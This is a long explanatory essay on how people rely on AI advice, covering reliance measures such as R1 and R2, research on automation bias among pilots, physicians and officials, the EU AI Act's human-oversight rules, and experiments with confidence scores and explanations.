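Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do with advice. A simple measure is the "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "weight of advice", which is how far people move towards the system's figure. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the advice.

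An obvious improvement is to count how often people end up agreeing with right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this gives people credit for cases in which the advice merely confirmed what they already thought. They therefore have each person answer, see the advice and answer again, and they count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. This gives two measures, here called R1 and R2:

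R1 = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all own errors on which the advice was right

R2 = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all own right answers on which the advice was wrong

Schemmer and his co-authors call R1 "relative AI reliance" and R2 "relative self-reliance". A low R1 means under-reliance, and a low R2 means over-reliance. A person who always follows the system has an R1 of 1 and an R2 of 0, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. For someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows it in a fixed share of disagreements, R1 and R2 will add up to about 1. A higher total shows that the person can tell the difference at least sometimes.

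In a test of the measures, 200 people had to spot fake hotel reviews and earned 12 cents for each right answer. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's verdict raised R1 from 30% to 39%, while R2 hardly changed. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used R1 and nine used R2. Many used an older classification, which counts a case as over-reliance when the person and the system are both wrong from the start, even though the advice changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were lay people or online workers, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI system, so the results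 may not carry over to radiologists reading scans. Few studies tracked reliance over time, which is necessary to see whether it responds to a change in the system.

Asking for a first answer also has practical problems. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many workplaces people see the AI's recommendation together with the case and never decide alone. Giving a first answer may also anchor them to it. A radiologist who has just recorded "no tumour" may be slower to change her mind, which would lower her R1 and raise her R2. But calculating R1 and R2 requires a first answer. As a compromise, a hospital could ask for first answers on a random sample of scans.

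### A campaign and a course over 100 cases

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system. Alone, she would get 70 right and the system would get 80 right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 56 questions, only she is right on 14, only the system is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the 38 questions that only one of them gets right, and she keeps her answer on the 62 where they agree.

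At first she corrects 12 of the 24 errors where the system is right, and keeps 10 of her 14 right answers where the system is wrong. Her total is 56 + 12 + 10 = 78. She switches to the system's answer in 16 of the 38 disagreements (42%), rightly in 12 and wrongly in 4.

Her employer then runs a campaign to raise trust in the system. She now corrects 20 of her errors but keeps only 3 of her right answers, for a total of 79. If the employer had instead given her a course on when the system tends to be wrong, she might have corrected 18 errors and kept 11 right answers, for a total of 85.

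| | Own errors corrected (of 24) | Own right answers kept (of 14) | Disagreements settled for the system | Right answers with a system that is 80% accurate | Right answers with a system that is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 10 | 42% | 78 | 71 |
| After the campaign | 20 | 3 | 82% | 79 | 63 |
| After the course | 18 | 11 | 55% | 85 | 77.5 |

The campaign almost doubles her reliance on the system but adds only one right answer, because she corrects eight more errors but also abandons seven more right answers. An employer who measured only her reliance would greatly overestimate the campaign's success. She would have got slightly more answers right by copying every answer from the system. Only the course meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which is that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

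Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that the accuracy of people's decisions is a poor measure of whether their trust fits the system. An AI system is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the system less often than before, in 30% of cases, but it is right in all of them. With the second, they follow it in 90% of cases and are wrong every time they overrule it. Their accuracy rises only because they follow a fairly good system more often.

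The last column of the table shows what happens if the system's accuracy falls to 60% and the person's habits (her R1 and R2) stay the same. She and the system are now both right on 42 questions, only she is right on 28, only the system is right on 18, and both are wrong on 12. With her original habits she gets 42 + 9 + 20 = 71. After the campaign she gets 63, seven fewer than she would get without the system. After the course she would get 77.5 on average.

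Whether the campaign helped her therefore depends on the system's accuracy. With these habits, she does better than she did at the start only if the system is more than about 78% accurate, just below its original 80%. If accuracy falls below about 69%, she would do better without the system. After the course, the system would help her unless its accuracy fell below 40%.

In practice, her habits would probably change as she noticed more errors, which would reduce the losses. Her errors and the system's may also overlap more than the example assumes, because some questions are hard for both. She and the system would then disagree less often, and the campaign and the course would each make less difference.

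The example also shows how R1 and R2 relate to the manipulation test. After the course, the share of disagreements in which she sides with the system falls from 55% to 42% when the system gets worse; after the campaign, it falls only from 82% to 80%. After the course she rejects most wrong advice, so she follows the system less when more of its advice is wrong, even if she never notices that its overall accuracy has fallen. A high total of R1 and R2 is therefore an easily obtained sign that reliance will respond to quality. But this holds only if she can recognise the new errors as easily as the old ones, and a faulty update may introduce errors of a kind she has never seen.

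### Which system, for which task

All these measures describe how particular people use one system for one kind of task. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defines trustworthiness in a similarly specific way. A contract has to specify the data the system will work on, the tasks it will perform and what counts as success, and the system's trustworthiness is the probability, given the available evidence, that it will succeed. The phrase "trust in AI" specifies none of these things, so nobody could say what level of such trust would be right.

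Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and his co-authors quote, writes that he trusts his word processor with simple documents, is confident that it will crash on long ones, and becomes wary of many of its functions after every upgrade. A single score for his trust in word processors would hide these differences.

A general call for more trust can also be right for one system and wrong for another. Shen mentions two accidents that needed opposite remedies. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed, whereas the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the computer's route and hit a reef. More trust in automation might have saved the ship but not the aircraft.

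AI models may likewise differ in how often they guess instead of responding "I don't know." Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first guesses wrongly on 30 and the second on four, and both respond "I don't know" to the rest. A user who accepted every answer would be right about 67% of the time with the first model and 94% with the second. A campaign that made people equally willing to accept answers from "AI" would do far more harm to users of the first model. This comparison applies only to factual questions, since a model's readiness to guess may not be a drawback for someone who wants ten possible names for a shop.

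A usable target would name the system, its version, the task and the people who rely on it. A hospital might require that radiologists reading adults' chest scans with the current version of its tool keep at least 80% of their right answers when the tool is wrong, and correct at least 70% of their errors when it is right. The hospital would have to measure both rates again after each update. For a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, nobody could do this for every task, so an official would have to start with the tasks where a wrong answer does the most damage.

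## Automation bias and the rules written against it

Many rules on AI rely on a person, such as a radiologist making the final decision on a scan or a caseworker reviewing a held claim, to catch a system's mistakes. This safeguard can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it merits. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1990s, and the EU's AI Act mentions it by name.

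### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if her tool marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and she orders a biopsy, although the scan gives her good reason not to. She makes an error of omission if the tool marks nothing and she misses a tumour that she would have found without it. Researchers who ask participants for an answer, show them the tool's advice and then ask again will tend to miss errors of omission, because the participants have already looked for problems before the absence of a warning could discourage them from looking.

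People can follow wrong advice without being biased. If a tool is right in most of its disagreements with a radiologist, and she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, she does best to follow it every time, even though she will sometimes be wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, accordingly describe automation bias as people's failure to detect errors when they have the information to do so.

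### Research on pilots and automation

The first studies were mostly about aircraft and industrial control. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with an automated system. "Use" is choosing to switch it on or off, "misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it, as when operators ignore an alarm that has often been false. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who have to work with the system.

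Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied misuse in simulated flight. In an experiment published in 1999, some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the computer did not flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. In a 1998 study, some airline pilots also "remembered" warning signs that had not been there.

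In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See connected this work to trust. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse, so they advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions to verify the system's output prevented it, though Green (2021) acknowledges in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that training can help somewhat.

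### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias, which call for different remedies. One is that people save effort by accepting the system's answer instead of looking further, since nobody can examine everything. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that reducing operators' mental load can reduce the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey put more emphasis on divided attention. When a person has several tasks at once, the automated one is easy to neglect because it seems to need no supervision.

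People may also defer to a system as an authority. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

A person who shares a decision with a machine may also feel less responsible for it. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of a trial with physicians, lists this among the likely causes of automation bias. According to *Computer Says No*, people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly. The 1998 study of pilots suggests that managers cannot simply impose this feeling. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempt to make some of them accountable had no significant effect.

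A warning about automation bias may make people less deferential to a system's recommendations, but it does little to reduce their workload. A caseworker with 80 files to finish by five o'clock may know all about the bias and still have no time to check the recommendations.

Better systems can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a hospital's tool gives wrong advice on 100 of every 1,000 scans, and radiologists catch half of these mistakes, so 50 reach patients. An upgrade cuts the mistakes to 40, but radiologists now see them so rarely that they catch only a quarter, and 30 reach patients. The upgrade is worthwhile, but the radiologists now catch ten mistakes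 instead of 50, and the hospital would be wrong to count on them for the same protection.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether a course on AI protects doctors from a language model's errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the investigators inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

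Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received the errors. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

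These averages understate the effect on the cases where the advice was wrong. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the physicians given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, almost 29 percentage points below the other group.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so this gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If the physicians would have got 70% of these cases right alone, wrong advice lowered their score by eight points, and right advice raised the other group's by the remaining 20 or so. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that the course was not enough to protect them from wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues,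 2026) reports a later trial with 72 physicians, in which cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating on about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong on more than half of the scans with a wrong suggestion. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to this by giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

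### Cadets, civil servants and judges

Kahn and her co-authors found less automation bias among people with military training. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed, and the cadets did so less often.

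Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. There were only two possible answers, so many members of the public were doing little better than guessing and had good reason to take advice. Lower trust does not explain the difference, because the two groups had almost the same average score on a trust questionnaire (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1).

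The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they said it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, regardless of what they had said about testing. The cadets were therefore responding to a claim about quality, which a vendor could also make about a bad system.

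Some studies of public decisions have found no automation bias. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to machines, although participants may have given both kinds of advice too much weight.

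In a second study, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, again whether it came from an algorithm or a person. If caseworkers did the same, they would correct the software's mistakes about some claimants but not others. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable results for civil servants from before the scandal.

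In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But interviewees can report only the deference they notice in themselves, and Green cites experiments in which an algorithm changed how people made decisions without their realising it.

Judges in several parts of the United States have often departed from algorithmic advice without improving their decisions. According to Green, they frequently detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A warning against trusting algorithms too much would not correct these judges, though it might help the London police officers.

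### The cost of ignoring good advice

Too little reliance on automation can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Cheng and colleagues note that people often discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still forecasts better than a human would.

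A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, suggests how much a health service could lose by refusing a good AI system. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of the cancers that came to light at screening or before the next one, against 73.8% for the usual reading, with no more false alarms.

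The benefit to patients is less certain than these figures suggest. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial also compared two ways of organising screening and did not test how individual radiologists respond to advice, so it does not measure under-reliance directly. Even so, a radiologist who had learned only to be suspicious of AI would be poorly prepared to work with this kind of system.

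### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to keep automation bias in mind, which the article describes as a tendency to follow the output automatically or depend on it too much. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

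Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think this division of duties fits the causes of the bias poorly. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions. For example, a vendor could print a clear warning in the manual, and the hospital could then double the number of scans each radiologist has to read. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to address the causes they control, and they consider this a plausible reading of the two articles together.

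These duties do not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The first date would normally apply to the benefits office's software and the second probably to the hospital's tool. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, and European bodies are still working on the technical standards that would turn it into detailed instructions.

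Military rules also address automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that, as Kahn and colleagues report, urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of such bias. The declaration also focuses on over-reliance, although the Vincennes disaster involved under-reliance.

### Awareness and a measured fall in errors

A radiologist can be fully aware of automation bias and still miss the tumours that her tool misses. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring them only to inform overseers about the bias, without checking whether this changes anything. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, which in their view means assessing whether the measures work.

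*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to show compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work to see whether they detect and correct the system's errors.

| What overseers need to do | Item on a checklist | Result of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | They have had adequate training | They can predict which scans it tends to misread |
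| Remain aware of automation bias | They know that they may trust it too much | They reject wrong advice and still accept right advice |
| Overrule the system | They have written authority to do so | They overrule it on the right scans |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | They halt it in time during a drill |

Checklists take little effort, but a hospital could tick every item without catching any more errors. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards an organisation could justify almost any arrangement after the fact. Tests are more informative, but they need time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat them, for example after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough answer.

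Such tests are expensive because they require many cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a course has raised the share of wrong suggestions that its radiologists catch from 60% to 70%. It would need roughly 350 wrong suggestions before the course and 350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard. It would also have to include right suggestions, since radiologists who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If it planted errors far more often than they occur in practice, the radiologists might become more vigilant than usual, and the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

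Proving the bias in court would be harder still. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely shows that automation bias was the cause, and that re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and whether their recorded decision times suggest inattention. For some decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. An employer's AI system might select three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. A provider that wants women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's would count this as unfair, because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but the employer's overseer might reasonably disagree.

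Laux and Ruschemeier also think that the Act's focus on one bias could lead people to rely on AI too little. A provider could reduce over-reliance by having the system express doubt about all its output, but overseers would then reject good advice too. They think legislators saw wrongly rejecting an AI's recommendation as less of a problem than wrongly following one. That may be a defensible way to protect human autonomy, but it harms a patient whose tumour goes untreated because a radiologist rejected a correct warning. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on all the relevant biases, so that the requirements could change with the evidence.

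### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green's objection is more fundamental. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

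The first flaw arises partly because an agency usually adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. Explanations of the predictions do not reliably help, and in some of the studies Green cites they made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

Green illustrates the second flaw with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use scores that may never do so. In Green's view, the judges' discretion eased the court's concerns about COMPAS without making the scores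 more accurate or fair.

Human oversight also gives the people in charge someone else to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible for the arrest. Parasuraman and Riley would have called the decision to use it abuse of automation.

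Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an algorithm is so flawed that it needs frequent correction, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

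Defenders of oversight can reply that the evidence is less one-sided than the first flaw suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no special deference to algorithms, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Defenders can also point out that the law has changed. Green objects that an organisation can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even if an employee formally makes that decision.

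Green's advice to improve or abandon flawed algorithms may also be too strict. An algorithm that needs frequent corrections can still be worth using if it makes different errors from people and they can recognise its errors. Green could accept this if an agency had evidence for it, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who must provide the evidence, and when. He would require it before an agency adopts the system. This requirement is more demanding than Article 14, even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, because it also allows for the conclusion that no available form of oversight is good enough.

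His proposal for public approval is less convincing. Aaronson and Moreno found that few people take part even in national consultations on AI, and a plan for one city's benefits software would probably attract fewer. But the requirement for evidence does not depend on a large turnout. An official could apply it to the benefits office by asking how many wrongful holds its caseworkers found last year and how many they missed.

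### Why raising operators' trust works against oversight

A document can consistently aim to raise the public's trust and require staff to be vigilant, since vigilant staff give the public a good reason to trust a system. The two aims conflict when an organisation also tries to raise the trust of the staff who check the system. A hospital that wants its radiologists to be more confident in a tool is asking them to look less carefully for the errors it relies on them to catch.

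Suppose a benefits office's software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a caseworker checks 600 at random. She corrects four in five of the wrong decisions she checks and mistakenly overturns one in 50 of the right ones. She therefore corrects 24 mistakes and adds about 11, a net gain of about 13 right decisions. If her managers then persuade her to trust the software more and she checks only 300, the gain falls to about six.

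Her managers might reply that the software is better than this. If only ten of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, her 600 checks would correct about five mistakes and add about 12, so the office would make fewer mistakes if she checked less. This is a sound argument for trusting the software more, but an office that makes it cannot also count her review as a safeguard.

Trusting the software more does not reduce a caseworker's contribution if she does so selectively. In every 1,000 valid claims, the 100 from recent movers account for 11 of the software's 20 wrongful holds. A caseworker who knew this could trust the software less on those claims and more on the rest. She would come across 11 of the 20 mistakes by checking the 100 claims from recent movers, compared with an expected two by checking 100 claims at random.

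## Experiments that try to match trust to accuracy

A caseworker who knows that her office's software often makes mistakes on claims from people who recently moved can check those claims first. Most users know much less about where their system goes wrong. Designers have tried to tell them by displaying the system's confidence or explaining its advice, and have tried to make them more careful by delaying the advice or showing how past decisions turned out. Many of these designs change how much people trust a system or how often they follow its advice, but few have made people's decisions more accurate.

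### Confidence scores

A confidence score tells the user how likely the advice is to be right. Users should then follow advice that has a high score and use their own judgement when the score is low. The scores must be accurate, so that advice scored at 90% is right about nine times in ten.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment on matching trust to accuracy, with 72 people recruited online. Participants guessed from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own guess and a model's. They gained five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Only half of them saw how often the model was right about similar people.

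Showing participants the model's confidence scores changed their trust as intended. When the model was more than 80% confident, participants who saw the scores chose its answer more often than those who did not. Participants without scores relied on the model about equally whether it was confident or not. But the scores did not make final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when participants saw a low score and relied on their own judgement instead, they did no better than the model.

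Calibrated trust has limits. If a radiologist's tool reports low confidence on a blurred scan, she benefits only if she can read the scan better than the tool or can order another scan.

### What language models know and what users think they know

Chatbots do not usually display a confidence score, so users have to judge from an answer's wording how likely it is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

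The study had 301 participants and used three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right.

Two measures compare such estimates with the truth. For calibration error, researchers group the answers by how confident people were in them, and take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that was right:

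calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a user is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The second measure, discrimination, is the probability that the user gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

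When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants' discrimination was 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not include this information. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers on it.

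In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations, 34 for the short ones, and about nine for those that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

Participants understood the wording, and their confidence rose with the model's stated certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Longer answers would therefore increase trust in a chatbot without giving users a better reason to trust it.

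The researchers then simulated what would happen if a model used "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. They kept only the participants' estimates for which the wording fit the model's confidence. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, nobody had used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used one for months might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or stop noticing them.

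Participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording matched the model's confidence. They lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the models, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, though, a user who learns that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone, so these results may understate the value of honest wording.

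Newer experiments show that the effect of displaying uncertainty depends on the format. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking a model's uncertainty on individual words led people to agree with it more, without helping them find its errors. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the cited source gives an answer little support.

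### Explanations

Guidelines on trustworthy AI often ask for explanations, in the hope that users will notice when a system's reasons are bad. Early studies seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. Anything that led people to follow it more, including a bad explanation, would have improved their results.

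The study matched the AI's accuracy to that of its 1,626 participants, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. In some versions, the AI showed only its answer and a confidence score. In others, it also highlighted the words behind its judgement of a review or, for the logic questions, gave an explanation written by an expert.

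On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people.

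*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar failure in which people relied on the AI too little. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have expected to do much better by copying it. Participants who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to change them, which suggests that overconfidence in one's own judgment can also lead people to rely on an AI too little.

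Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations do help under some conditions (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by checking. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort, so people skip it and accept the advice.

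To test this, researchers asked 731 people to find the way out of mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest (50 squares by 50), it reduced over-reliance and made people's answers more accurate. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") explained the same route, but was so tedious to follow that it did no better than no explanation. When the AI's route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.

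Participants also followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a person who checks every suggestion perfectly earns an average of ten cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent more at the lower rate. It is therefore reasonable to accept the AI's answer without checking at the lower rate.

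These explanations worked because they exposed the AI's errors. Few real explanations do this as clearly. If a hospital's tool outlines a suspicious area on a scan, the radiologist knows where to look, but the outline doesn't show her when the area is harmless, as a line crossing a wall showed that a path through the maze was wrong. It also doesn't help her find a tumour that the tool has missed. A chatbot that quotes the paragraph behind its answer comes closer to the maze explanations, if the user can open the document and find the paragraph there.

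### Making people think first

Another approach is to withhold the advice until the user has had a chance to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score.

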